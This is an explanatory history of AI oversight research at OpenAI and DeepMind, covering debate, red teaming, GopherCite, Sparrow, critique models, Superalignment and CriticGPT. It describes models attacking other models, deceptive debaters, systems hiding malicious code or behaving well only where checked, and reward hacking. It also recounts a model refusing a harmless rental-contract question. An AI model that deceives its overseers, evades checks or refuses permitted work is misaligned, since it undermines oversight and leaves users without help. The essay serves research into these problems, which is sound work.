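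In the human debates, a small group of people wrote the rules, played the games and looked for the loopholes, so the results show that the problem can occur but not how often a trained model would exploit it. Experiments with models have not answered that question either. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can keep going for hours, so a long obfuscated argument would hardly have had time to appear.

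### The end of the debate group at OpenAI

Irving's role had shrunk by the December 2020 post. Barnes and Christiano were its researchers, and they thanked Irving, who had probably moved to DeepMind by then, for comments on drafts. William Saunders built the web interface for the debates, Joe Collman helped design the structured rules, and four others took part in many of the debates. The work went on for about a year without Irving and produced its most important finding in that time.

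The group then broke up. Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit for theoretical work. Dario Amodei left at about the same time to help found Anthropic, so none of the three people who proposed debate in 2018 remained at OpenAI. Barnes stayed until at least April 2021. She later joined Christiano's centre to test AI models' capabilities, and her project became METR, an independent organisation that evaluates models for dangerous abilities.

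OpenAI does not seem to have published another debate experiment. The closest follow-up is its 2022 work on training models to write critiques of text. Saunders and Long Ouyang, another of the four main researchers from 2019, both contributed to it. A person evaluates each critique and no opponent argues back, which removes much of the purpose of the game Irving and his co-authors designed but also makes the experiment much simpler.

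Irving's departure explains this change poorly. The departures of Christiano and Barnes fit the dates better, and the two had just reported an obstacle they did not know how to overcome. A company could reasonably have preferred the simpler method because of that obstacle alone.

### Two alignment teams at DeepMind

Irving and Jan Leike probably overlapped at DeepMind for about a year, until Leike left in early 2021. Gleave worked for both as an intern. In 2019 he and Leike developed a method for evaluating reward models, and in 2021 he and Irving studied how uncertain a reward model should be. DeepMind was therefore already researching reward models before Irving arrived.

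Irving brought to DeepMind a conviction that safety research had to be done with language models. At OpenAI, he told Filan, he, Christiano and Amodei had worked mostly with thought experiments and toy models until they reached methods that required people and machines to talk problems through. He also argued that supervising a system in any field, whether robotics or medicine, will require language as well as knowledge of that field, so researchers who work on language itself have only one thing to get right. At DeepMind he helped build the models as well as the safety methods. He co-wrote the 2021 paper on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and his team later used Chinchilla, a stronger model a quarter of the size.

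By 2022 Irving was leading DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team. In a hiring notice that spring, DeepMind distinguished it from Rohin Shah's Alignment Team. Shah's team looked for new approaches. It ran many small projects at once, judged them partly on abstract arguments about whether they could work for much stronger systems, and gave its members a lot of freedom to choose projects. Irving's team had fewer projects and tried to make the most promising approaches work on DeepMind's strongest models.

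The notice set out the Scalable Alignment Team's plan for addressing three ways that training a model on human judgements can go wrong. The people judging might miss errors, the model's real reasoning might stay hidden, and a model that reasons well in one situation might fail in another.

- **Help for human supervisors.** People would get advice from peers and experts, while the agent would explain itself, cite evidence and argue against itself when it was wrong.
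- **Explanations that match the reasoning.** The agent's account should reflect how it really reached its answer, either because it reasons in the open or because researchers can read its internal workings.
- **Red teaming.** Attackers would search for failures that do not turn up in ordinary use.

The team argued that none of these would be enough alone. An agent that gives people helpful explanations might decide first and make up the reasons afterwards. A faithful account of its reasoning would be useless if it was too long to read. Even an agent that gave short, faithful explanations might fail in rare cases that only an attacker would find, and attackers need the rest of the plan to know what counts as a failure.

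In the notice, the team presented debate as one way to help human supervisors. They described it as the 2018 paper had, as choosing one path through a vast tree of possible arguments. But they expected the final system to look quite different, and wrote that the right way to understand the idea was that "agents should critique themselves".

Irving's view had moved in the same direction. He told Filan that the 2018 design, in which two machines argue and a person only gives a verdict at the end, was "just not the right thing to do", because people need to ask questions and say what they have understood so far. He expected good debaters to start these exchanges themselves, since a debater who thinks she is winning has a reason to check what the judge believes while there is still time to correct a misunderstanding. Filan worried that debaters who learn so much about the judge might use it to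 manipulate the judge. Irving preferred to accept that risk, saying he wouldn't feel safe with a strong, malicious debater whose only weakness was a poor understanding of the person it was talking to.

Two details in the notice seem to have come from OpenAI. The team named cross-examination, the rule from the 2019 physics debates, as a way to build red teaming into training. It was also hiring cognitive scientists to run experiments with people, some involving only people, much as OpenAI had advertised for social scientists in 2019. The notice does not name obfuscated arguments, the problem that had stopped Barnes and Christiano about 17 months earlier. Irving had read their drafts and knew of the problem, but he told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he had not fully understood it until a couple of years earlier, when he was leaving DeepMind or had already left.

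### Models that attack models

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez, Irving and their co-authors used Gopher to attack a chatbot built from Gopher. They gave the attacking model a prompt as simple as the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and it wrote hundreds of thousands of questions. The chatbot answered them, and a classifier trained to spot offensive language scored the replies. The researchers then trained the attacker further, partly by rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. The attacks produced tens of thousands of offensive replies. By changing the prompt, the researchers could also target particular weaknesses, such as leaking private information or insulting certain groups of people.

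Filan objected that the method seems to need a very good classifier. Irving replied that it needs one that rarely misses a failure, and that false alarms matter less. Suppose a model gives 10,000 bad replies to a million questions, and a classifier with a low threshold for flagging catches all of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. People then have about 60,000 replies to check instead of a million. That is still a lot of reading, but their corrections can also improve the classifier for the next round.

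Irving called the experiment a very primitive first example of the self-play in debate. Both sides were Gopher and so had the same abilities, which he thought important because a model is well placed to find its own weak points. But only the attacker was trained, and the chatbot could not defend its answers. The method also depends on someone recognising a bad reply, which is easy when the reply is an insult but hard when it contains a subtle error in a long argument.

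### GopherCite and the price of a second quotation

GopherCite came closer to the problem of the ten-minute editor. Its first authors were Jacob Menick, Maja Trebacz and Vladimir Mikulik, and it was meant to make a model's factual claims easier to check. Most raters would not know, for example, whether an answer about how long George Washington lived was right. GopherCite ran a Google search, read one of the results, and gave a short answer with an exact quotation from that page. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The team then used these judgments to train GopherCite further by RLHF.

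Raters approved 80% of GopherCite's answers on Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people had typed into Google, and 67% on a selection from ELI5, which contains requests for simple explanations. The team also used the reward model's scores to choose which questions GopherCite should decline to answer. When it skipped the third of ELI5 questions on which its answers scored worst, raters approved 80% of the rest. For every 100 questions, it gave about 13 fewer good answers and 20 fewer bad ones, which is probably a good trade for anyone who relies on the answers.

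These figures measure approval, not accuracy. A web page may repeat the myth that Napoleon was unusually short, and a model that cites it gives a plausible answer backed by a real quotation. Irving thought such cases were infrequent but told Filan that the team had no good estimate. Filan pointed out that the training rewards a model for finding the most convincing quotation for whatever it has already said. Irving agreed that one quotation is never enough. The plan was to use several quotations next and let an opponent reply with others. Against the Napoleon myth, the opponent could quote a historian who had converted his height from old French units.

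That plan explains why Irving saw GopherCite as groundwork for debate. A debate ends at a fact that the judge can check, and quotations add many such facts to the limited number that every judge already knows. Quotations also let his team move away from summarising, which he and his OpenAI colleagues had chosen because a rater seemed to need only the article. He had since found that raters needed more than that, because good summaries explain jargon, and the summaries in one dataset converted currencies using figures that the writers had looked up elsewhere.

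The 2021 project with Gleave looked for ways to spend less on human judgements by asking people only about the cases from which a reward model would learn most. A reward model can be uncertain about a case without having much to learn from it. If a rater's choice between two poems depends on their mood, asking again teaches the model very little, whereas an unfamiliar factual question may teach it a lot. Gleave and Irving tried to separate these two kinds of uncertainty by training several versions of a reward model and measuring how much they disagreed. The combined predictions were well calibrated, but the disagreement was only weakly related to the mistakes. Irving called it a partial negative result. The weak relationship may be partly due to all the versions starting from the same language model, since training ten separate copies of Chinchilla would have been too expensive. Even copying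 only the fifth of Chinchilla that the team would normally adjust takes 28 gigabytes of memory per copy.

### Sparrow, and a poem it should not have written

In September 2022 the team combined several of these parts in Sparrow, a chatbot built on Chinchilla. Like GopherCite, it could search the web and show its evidence. Its main novelty was how people judged it. Earlier projects had mostly asked raters which of two answers was better, which put politeness and truth on a single scale. The Sparrow researchers wrote 23 rules in plain language, such as not making threats and not pretending to be human, and asked raters about each rule separately. In some sessions, a participant received one rule and tried to get Sparrow to break it. The researchers used the results to train a model that predicts whether a reply breaks a given rule. They then trained Sparrow against this model and an ordinary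 reward model at the same time.

For factual questions, the evidence Sparrow gave supported its answer 78% of the time. Participants who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, about a third of the rate for the same model guided only by a prompt. The rules made the human judgements more specific and so easier to make well. The method also depended heavily on which rules were on the list, because nobody probes for a fault that no rule covers. Several of Sparrow's authors, including Trebacz, later worked on oversight at OpenAI.

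In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving recalled a failure from this project. Sparrow had learned, mostly while answering factual questions, to avoid racist remarks. The team then trained it on some poems so that it could write poetry as well. It still answered factual questions without racism, but it was, he said, "very happy to write incredibly horrible poetry about racism".

He told the story to explain the distrust of generalisation that had divided him from Amodei at OpenAI. Reed, the interviewer, objected that Sparrow was weak by today's standards and that a far more capable model would hardly refuse to make a racist remark and then put it into verse. Irving answered with an example from 2026, when Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, refused to help him with a question about his rental contract because it mistook the question for something like a cyberattack.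 He accepted that generalisation may improve as models do, but thought developers were relying on it too much. Both stories are only anecdotes, and the second is an error of excessive caution, which does less harm than the failure in the first. But the Sparrow story fits the logic of the rules, because the training had covered one kind of conversation thoroughly and a fault that the probing was meant to remove came back in a new kind.

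### Debate, or preparation for it

Filan's first question to Irving in 2022 was what had happened to AI safety via debate. Irving said he was "building up towards it" and had not yet implemented the full system. The published work supports both statements.

| Project | What it could contribute to a debate | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | A model looks for the failures of its equal | The target does not learn or reply, and a classifier is the judge |
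| GopherCite | Evidence on which a judge can settle a point | There is one side, with one quotation |
| Uncertainty estimation | A way to spend judges' time well | There are no debaters, and the method did not beat simpler ones |
| Sparrow | Conversation with people, under explicit rules | People make the attacks, not a rival model |

None of these projects was a debate under the 2018 definition. The hiring notice defined debate as agents that critique themselves, and under that definition red teaming qualifies and the others are at least related. But a definition that wide would also include OpenAI's critique models, so it doesn't help much to identify what was distinctive about Irving's programme. It may be fairer to judge the programme by the next steps he named in advance, which were several quotations, replies from an opponent, and long exchanges over many turns. His team had not published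 any of them by the time he left DeepMind.

Some of the preparation was unavoidable. In 2019 no model could argue well enough to debate, so Barnes used people. By 2022 DeepMind had Gopher and Chinchilla, but Irving still described them as able to do many things, none of them reliably. He thought this unreliability mattered less for an attacker, which needs to succeed only some of the time, than for a debater, whose every turn counts. DeepMind's team also built reusable tools, such as the software for training GopherCite on human preferences, which it used for red teaming with hardly any changes.

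However, the OpenAI programme's work was now split between two groups. Barnes and Christiano had worked on the rules of debate with human players and found a serious flaw, obfuscated arguments. Irving's group had the models and worked on the components of debate without testing its rules. It is impossible to know whether people or models would have found a way past obfuscated arguments if both had been in one place. Because of the split, Irving's own experiments in his first three years at DeepMind left the strongest published objection to his method largely unanswered.

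Irving returned to the rules of debate in his last weeks at DeepMind. DeepMind dates the doubly-efficient debate paper, which he wrote with Brown-Cohen and colleagues, to 23 November 2023, and he left for the institute the next month. "Doubly efficient" means that the work is manageable for both the honest debater and the judge. The paper treats human judgement as something a computation can consult, as a program might query a database. One debater writes out the steps, the other points to a step that is wrong, and the judge needs to consult human judgement only a few times, however long the computation is. The honest debater wins even against a dishonest one who does exponentially more work, but must still be able to write out the whole computation in steps a person could judge. If the computation is too long for that, the debaters have to break it down recursively, and the problem of obfuscated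 arguments returns. Brown-Cohen and Irving took up that case the following year, and their work later led to a protocol called prover-estimator debate. The 2023 paper is entirely theoretical and includes no experiments with language models or human judges.

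## Jan Leike's move to OpenAI

Jan Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021, after four years at DeepMind, and became its head of alignment that year, according to a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. He does not seem to have explained the move in public, and his own web page covers his work at both companies without giving a reason for it.

Leike may have been attracted by the vacancies in OpenAI's safety leadership, but this is a guess based on the timing. He arrived while Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others who had led the company's safety research were leaving. Amodei had been head of safety, and The Decoder reports that the group with whom he founded Anthropic objected to OpenAI's more commercial direction after Microsoft became involved in 2019. His sister Daniela, another Anthropic founder, had led safety and policy at OpenAI until December 2020. Dario Amodei and Christiano had both worked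 with Leike on the 2017 paper about learning from comparisons, so OpenAI was losing two experts in the method as it hired a third.

The turnover also makes Leike's influence hard to isolate, because some of what OpenAI did next would have happened under anyone who kept the alignment team going.

### Feedback on Reddit summaries

OpenAI had shown that RLHF works on language models before Leike arrived. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, working without Leike, revised the method that Ziegler and colleagues had tried on GPT-2 the year before. Ziegler's team had collected labels while training ran, whereas Stiennon's team collected them in batches. They started with a model already trained to imitate people's summaries of Reddit posts. They then gathered summaries from the current model, the starting model and the people who wrote the posts,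 and asked evaluators to choose between pairs of summaries of the same post. Finally, they trained the summariser on these choices using the usual RLHF method.

The result was much better than imitation alone and even beat the human summaries. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* that the human summaries were easy to beat, because Reddit users often summarise their own posts badly. In his December 2022 essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike nevertheless called the work the first convincing evidence that RLHF works on language models and can teach them fuzzy, somewhat ambiguous goals.

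His arrival therefore cannot explain why OpenAI used RLHF. It might explain what OpenAI did about tasks on which raters needed help.

### Summarising a novel in pieces

Wu and colleagues worked on almost exactly the problem facing the editor who has ten minutes to judge a summary of a 600-page book. Six of the paper's seven authors had also written the Reddit paper, and the seventh was Leike. He and Christiano managed the team. Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021 and the paper came out that September, so the project probably began under him and ended under Leike.

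Software first cuts the book into passages short enough for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, which could take in about 1,500 words at a time. The model summarises each passage. The software joins ten or so of these summaries together, the model summarises the result, and the process repeats until one summary is left. Each step makes the text five to ten times shorter. At ten times, a 200,000-word novel shrinks to 20,000 words, then 2,000, then 200. The same model writes the summaries at every level, and its input includes the preceding summaries to give some context for a passage from chapter 30.

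People taught the model first by writing summaries and then by comparing pairs of summaries. At each level, a rater read only the text directly below, either a passage of the book or a set of summaries. Wu and colleagues estimated that each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much if raters had needed to read the whole book.

The test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the summaries from the best model scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries also received these scores, but on average people did significantly better. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

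In 2018 Leike and his co-authors had left open whether errors grow from level to level in recursive reward modelling. In this experiment they did, and raters scored whole-book summaries markedly lower than any of the separate steps because mistakes at every level ended up in the final text. In one passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks a character for her hand, which the model summarized as a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request was for a dance, but the model was given only the passage. Raters at higher levels could not easily have caught this, since they saw the summary and not the original text.

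Omissions are harder to deal with than errors of this kind. A clue in a mystery novel may look trivial until the last chapter. Resentment between two characters may build through details that are each too small for a chapter summary, and then nobody at the next level knows that a major theme is missing. Wu and colleagues hoped that more training at the upper levels would make the summaries more coherent. But models trained only on the opening of each book did about as well as models trained on all of it, and the last large model trained on whole books was noticeably worse than the one before.

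Wu and colleagues described their method as an instance of Christiano's iterated amplification. They said it could also count as recursive reward modelling if the lower summaries are seen as helping a person evaluate the higher ones. The experiment therefore fits the agenda of Christiano, the departing manager, at least as well as that of Leike, the arriving one. It was also simpler than the 2018 proposal, because a fixed program split up the task and no agent had to learn how to do it.

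### InstructGPT

OpenAI's best-known alignment result from these years came from applying RLHF, without recursion, to GPT-3, which would continue any text but often ignored what a user wanted. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected prompts that customers had submitted to OpenAI's API, had people compare the models' answers, and trained on the comparisons. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, differed from GPT-3 only in their training on human data.

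People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of an ordinary model 100 times its size. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Leike wrote in his optimism essay that even a gain equivalent to using a model five times larger would have greatly surprised him. He also wrote that the training used about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 episodes, few enough that people could have labelled every episode.

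Leike was one of 20 authors on Ouyang and colleagues' paper, along with Christiano, who had left OpenAI by then, and Amanda Askell, who co-wrote the 2019 essay about social scientists with Irving. Ouyang and colleagues took their goal of training models to act in accordance with a user's intention from Leike's 2018 paper, and cited the 2017 and 2020 papers for the method. Leike's contribution seems clearest in how they framed the problem.

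InstructGPT offers little evidence about oversight of difficult work because, as OpenAI noted, people could supervise most of its customers' tasks fairly easily. Even on these tasks, the models sometimes failed to follow simple instructions or made things up. Some customers also found them less creative than the original models, a problem OpenAI had not noticed from public benchmarks. But the project made RLHF the company's main technique for the models it sold, and OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT.

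### Eight critiques beside each summary

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested the kind of helper that recursive reward modelling needs. They trained a language model to summarise one aspect of a text and to point out flaws in such summaries. One text was a story about a quiet king who does every job himself and turns out to be Steve, the hero of the video game Minecraft. A summary of the setting placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the answer should mention the video game.

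Saunders and colleagues trained one model to both write and critique, so that the critic would have any information the writer had about its mistakes. The model learned both tasks by imitating human examples, without reinforcement learning.

In the main experiment, raters listed as many flaws in a summary as they could find. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model, ranked by predicted helpfulness, which they could adopt or edit. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, and from people who had deliberately planted a subtle flaw. Raters who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws and took slightly longer, mainly because they had more to write down.

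| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which raters found any flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws that raters found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws found per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Raters might have reported more flaws with a model's help only because they accepted whatever it suggested. To check this, Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had planted the flaws to judge each criticism. The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, so the raters had not simply become more gullible. The planted flaws are the most relevant to oversight because somebody had tried to mislead the rater, and even with help, raters missed more than half of them. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and the most common complaint was that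 a summary had left something out.

The experiment also used an easy task, since a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate one of these summaries unaided, according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022). The model had learned to write critiques from the same pool of raters, and human critiques were still substantially more helpful than the model's. Leike, the last of the paper's seven authors, later wrote that the result had raised his optimism about recursive reward modelling "a lot", but suggested that the raters might not have been very careful to begin with.

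A second part of the study tested whether the model's critiques included all the flaws it could detect. The model could also answer yes or no when asked whether a summary was flawed. If those answers identify bad summaries more reliably than the critiques do, the model can detect some flaws that its critiques leave out. Saunders and colleagues found such a gap, and saw no clear sign that it shrank as models got larger. Larger models did write better critiques of their own work, even though flaws in that work were harder to find.

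They did not train a summariser on the assisted judgements, which would have completed one round of recursive reward modelling. They were trying to measure how well that training might work before anyone attempted it. The book project had completed such a round, but its helpers only condensed text and did not look for mistakes.

### A plan with three parts

In August 2022 Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out OpenAI's plan on its website. The company would train AI systems with human feedback, train them to assist human evaluation, and train them to do alignment research. For the second part, the company said it wanted to use recursive reward modelling, debate and amplification, and that the first of these was its main direction at the time. By December Leike was calling the three parts RLHF, AI-assisted human evaluation and automated alignment research.

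The term "AI-assisted human evaluation" covers more than the 2018 proposal did. OpenAI's examples were the book summaries, the critiques, a forthcoming set of coding tasks and a model that browsed the web and supported its answers with quotations and links. The browsing model is very close to GopherCite, which Irving's group was building at DeepMind around the same time. Leike's and Irving's groups had different stated agendas but arrived at nearly the same experiment, so a project of this kind is poor evidence that either man brought it with him.

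Automated alignment research changed the purpose of the other two parts. The 2018 proposal set no fixed limit on how far the recursion could go. By 2022 OpenAI's position was that nobody knew of a solution that would scale indefinitely and that finding one was probably very hard. It aimed instead to build a system that could make better and faster progress on alignment than people, and have that system look for the rest of the solution. Leike wrote that recursive reward modelling would not scale forever, but only needed to scale far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research.

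This made the goal much more modest. A research assistant does not need a deep understanding of biology or human society, a persistent memory, or an internet connection. It can also be inefficient, since it doesn't compete with other companies' products. Leike also saw a danger that a power-seeking system could use its research to gain power over people, because that research would shape the next generation of AI systems. People would therefore need to examine the research more closely than other work.

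### Why checking should be easier than doing

The plan depends on evaluation being easier than generation. Leike and his coauthors had assumed this for many tasks in their 2018 paper, and he defended it at length in his optimism essay. He argued that football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build, and companies can judge employees in far less time than the employees spend working. He added that poor products fill the market where buyers cannot check quality, as with nutritional supplements.

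His most relevant example is academic research, since he wanted machines to do research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, typically takes over 1,000 hours, but reviewing one takes perhaps 12 hours in total. When the conference gave the same papers to two committees, they agreed on whether to accept or reject 77% of them. Leike called this incredibly high and compared it with the 70% to 80% agreement among people who rated outputs for OpenAI.

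The comparison favors the conference because its committees would agree more often by chance. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions, so two committees picking papers at random would agree more than 60% of the time, while two raters choosing at random between two outputs would agree half the time. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, because they can share a blind spot. The 77% agreement is informative, but it is a weak basis for handing research over to machines.

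Leike himself listed exceptions to the rule that checking work is easier than doing it. Writing one's own signature, for example, is easier than telling whether a given signature is genuine. He worried more about work designed to mislead. A malicious system could plant a hidden weakness in a new model just by controlling the randomness during its training, and a reviewer who did not know this was possible would approve the code. If reviewers avoid running a program because it might attack their computers, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

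In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) arranged tasks in levels by how people can check them. People can judge level-one tasks unaided. At level two, they need an assistant that has trained only on level-one tasks. Writing a large program is a level-two task, because nobody can find every bug in it, but a person can confirm a bug that a machine points out. Sometimes the proof that a bug exists is a complicated test program, which may have its own bugs. Checking that test program is then a level-two task, so writing the original program becomes a level-three task.

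Leike said the hard part was knowing when to trust the assistant. A model might be better than its trainers at recognising which level a task is on. It could then behave well on everything they can check and behave differently on a level-four task mistakenly included in level-three training. He did not know how to rule this out. But he thought level two alone would be very valuable, since it would include all alignment research whose flaws a person could confirm once someone had pointed them out.

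He also proposed a way to measure progress, which he credited to Saunders. Researchers take a real question and answer, and introduce a subtle flaw into a copy of the answer. They show each evaluator only one of the two versions, with or without an assistant, and see whether the evaluator finds the flaw. They don't need to know whether the original answer was perfect, because the copy is certainly worse. An audience member objected that evaluators might learn to recognise the marks of tampering instead of the flaw itself. Leike agreed that this could be difficult to prevent.

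### Obfuscated arguments and the unproven prime

Barnes and Christiano had reported the problem of obfuscated arguments just before Leike arrived, and thought it limited amplification as well as debate. In his reply, Leike used a difference between debate and recursive reward modelling. He described recursive reward modelling as relying on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation, and debate as relying on it only "to some extent".

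The objection, as Leike put it, is that some tasks are much harder to evaluate than to do. He took up Barnes and Christiano's example of a large number that may or may not be prime. He answered that a person can learn how a statistical test for prime numbers works and accept its result as sufficient evidence. He conceded that the case is harder when a system has a reliable "intuition" that a number is prime but can offer no evidence. If the system writes a program that depends on this intuition, the assistant can point out that the evidence is missing, and the reviewer rejects the program, whether the system is right or is trying to sneak in a bug.

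The rule also leads people to throw away good work. Leike discussed a system that predicts very well how drugs affect the body but cannot explain its predictions. Even with an assistant, people could not tell whether one of its drugs was safe without testing it on patients, and trials might miss side effects that take years to appear. He accepted that recursive reward modelling would not work well there. For alignment research, he thought that losing even a large amount of good work might be acceptable, and that the hardest obstacles would be elsewhere.

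The reply deals better with missing evidence than with misleading evidence. The dishonest player in the physics debates gave a long argument in which every step looked reasonable, and an assistant cannot dismiss such an argument just by noting that support is lacking. A stricter version of Leike's rule could cover this case by rejecting any argument too long to check in full, but it would also reject many true arguments, which was the original difficulty for the judge in a debate.

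He also argued that if models commonly held knowledge they could not express, the gap between their yes-or-no answers and their critiques ought to reveal it. He thought the gap in the 2022 study was surprisingly small, and his team had since struggled to produce a clean example of the problem, even with coding tasks built for the purpose. It worried him that the gap did not shrink as models grew. He warned against reading too much into favourable results, because nobody had yet tested the methods on systems smarter than people.

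### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to carry out the third part of the plan. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. The team aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI systems vastly smarter than people, within four years. It planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability, make sure it was aligned, and then use it to work on aligning superintelligence.

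Leike told 80,000 Hours that the four-year deadline was a compromise. Nobody knew how much time there was, so the team had picked an ambitious deadline that it still thought it could meet. Work on the safety of existing products, such as preventing people from misusing ChatGPT, would continue separately. The new team would prepare for models that could, for example, hide malicious code in a program too complicated for its reviewers to understand.

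OpenAI also promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". Leike explained that this included everything the company had ordered as well as what it could already use. One listener asked whether the promise was as generous as it sounded, since the company's spending on more capable models might grow quickly. The doubt is reasonable, because if OpenAI's computing power quadrupled over the four years, the promised fifth would become a twentieth of the total. Leike thought it was better to compare the promise with what OpenAI had previously spent on alignment, and he said the increase was much more than threefold. He also said the computing power was for work on the problem, so other teams might end up using much of it.

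The plan was to automate one kind of task after another, rather than replace researchers one at a time. Leike told Filan that machines would have to take over 99% or 99.9% of the tasks before people could produce 100 or 1,000 times as much research. He expected ordinary machine learning work, such as running experiments, to be automated anyway, because the whole industry wanted this. His team would focus on questions specific to alignment, including which experiments would improve scalable oversight.

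Filan raised the common criticism that a system clever and creative enough to solve alignment might already be dangerous, and that if its makers have managed to align it, there may be little left for it to solve. Leike replied that the system need not pursue long-term goals. It could do small, separate jobs, such as reading a finished paper and suggesting the next experiments, and people could reward each suggestion on its merits. Filan doubted that anyone could choose the next experiment well without the big picture. Leike answered that developers could describe the wider goals to the system without training it on whether the whole project succeeded four years later. He admitted that this would make the system less capable, and was willing to accept that.

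Leike expected a human-level system to align a slightly better successor, which would then align the next, rather than tackle superintelligence straight away. This resembles the recursion proposed in 2018, except that each system now does research on its successor as well as helping people judge it.

Recursive reward modelling was less prominent by this time. When Filan asked for examples of scalable oversight, Leike listed it second, after debate, and also mentioned amplification. Scalable oversight was one line of work alongside studying how models generalise from easy tasks to hard ones, examining their internals, and making them harder to manipulate. Leike resigned in May 2024, as Fortune reported, with about three years of the plan left.

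### Recursive reward modelling at DeepMind after 2021

Nobody at DeepMind seems to have continued the work under the name Leike gave it. DeepMind kept using reward models. GopherCite and Sparrow depended on them, and Gleave and Irving studied their uncertainty. But when its Scalable Alignment Team described in 2022 how AI might help human supervisors, it turned to debate, an idea Irving had brought from OpenAI.

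Part of the reasoning behind recursive reward modelling has since reappeared in DeepMind's work on debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by its alignment researchers, concerns reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model supplies the judgements that people supply in RLHF. The researchers expect developers to use each generation of AI systems to reward the next, much as Leike and his co-authors imagined agents helping to evaluate their successors. They use debate to keep those rewards accurate. People write the rules of the debate and audit the results, whereas in the 2018 scheme a person, with help, still rated the work at every level.

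## The DeepMind researchers behind OpenAI's critique models, and the end of Superalignment

In June 2024 OpenAI published CriticGPT, a model that points out mistakes in computer code. Two of its builders, Nat McAleese and Maja Trebacz, had worked with Geoffrey Irving at DeepMind on GopherCite and Sparrow, which showed people evidence for their answers. CriticGPT is therefore a good place to look for ideas that researchers may have carried from DeepMind to OpenAI. Jan Leike led the OpenAI team that produced CriticGPT, but by the time it came out, he had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

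### From GopherCite and Sparrow to OpenAI

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), which presented GopherCite, has eleven authors, at least four of whom later worked at OpenAI. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), which presented Sparrow, has 34 authors. The first four are credited equally, and three of them went to OpenAI.

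| Researcher | GopherCite | Sparrow | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Menick | Joint first author | Not an author | Training models; led GPT-4o mini |
| Maja Trebacz | Joint first author | Joint first author | CriticGPT, then automated code review |
| Nat McAleese | Author | Joint first author | CriticGPT, then reasoning models |
| Amelia (Mia) Glaese | Author | Joint first author | Head of alignment, then head of research and safety |
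| Francis Song (probably) | Author | Not an author | Reasoning models |

Song may also have moved to OpenAI. The page *Nat McAleese* in the publication database dblp lists a Francis Song as McAleese's co-author on OpenAI's 2025 paper about reasoning models in programming contests, but only the name links this person to the GopherCite author. McAleese and Trebacz had probably joined OpenAI by the end of 2023, since collecting CriticGPT's training data took several months.

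Researchers who changed employers did not always continue the same research. Menick left DeepMind two months after the GopherCite paper came out. According to The Org, he co-led the first stage of training for GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main commercial models, and in February 2025 joined Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. His career suggests that OpenAI valued people who could train large models, whatever the purpose of their earlier models. McAleese and Trebacz are the two whose published work stayed on oversight.

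### Bugs planted on purpose

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model that reads a question and an answer and writes a critique, quoting parts of the answer and commenting on each. One question was a request for a Python function that opens a file only if it is in the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get round this by giving another folder a similar name. For instance, a file in "/safedir-old" would pass.

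It is hard to train such a model because the rater doesn't know what a good critique should contain. A rater may be unable to confirm an obscure complaint, and is even less likely to notice that a critique has missed something. Many answers have no serious flaw to find in the first place. The researchers dealt with this by having contractors plant the flaws:

1. A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written, edited it to introduce a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in a review.
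2. The contractor ran an existing critique model on the code to check that it missed the bug at least once in three tries. The researchers did not strictly enforce this, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
3. The contractor ranked four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from their own description of the bug. They rated each for whether it caught the bug, whether it left out other serious problems, whether it included invented or trivial ones, and how helpful it was overall.
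4. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then trained the critique model on its scores by RLHF.

In 2023 Leike had proposed planted flaws as a measuring tool, and McAleese and colleagues also used them to produce training data. Models trained without the planted bugs did far worse, even at finding ordinary bugs. The researchers suspected that raters agree less when they have no known bug to look for.

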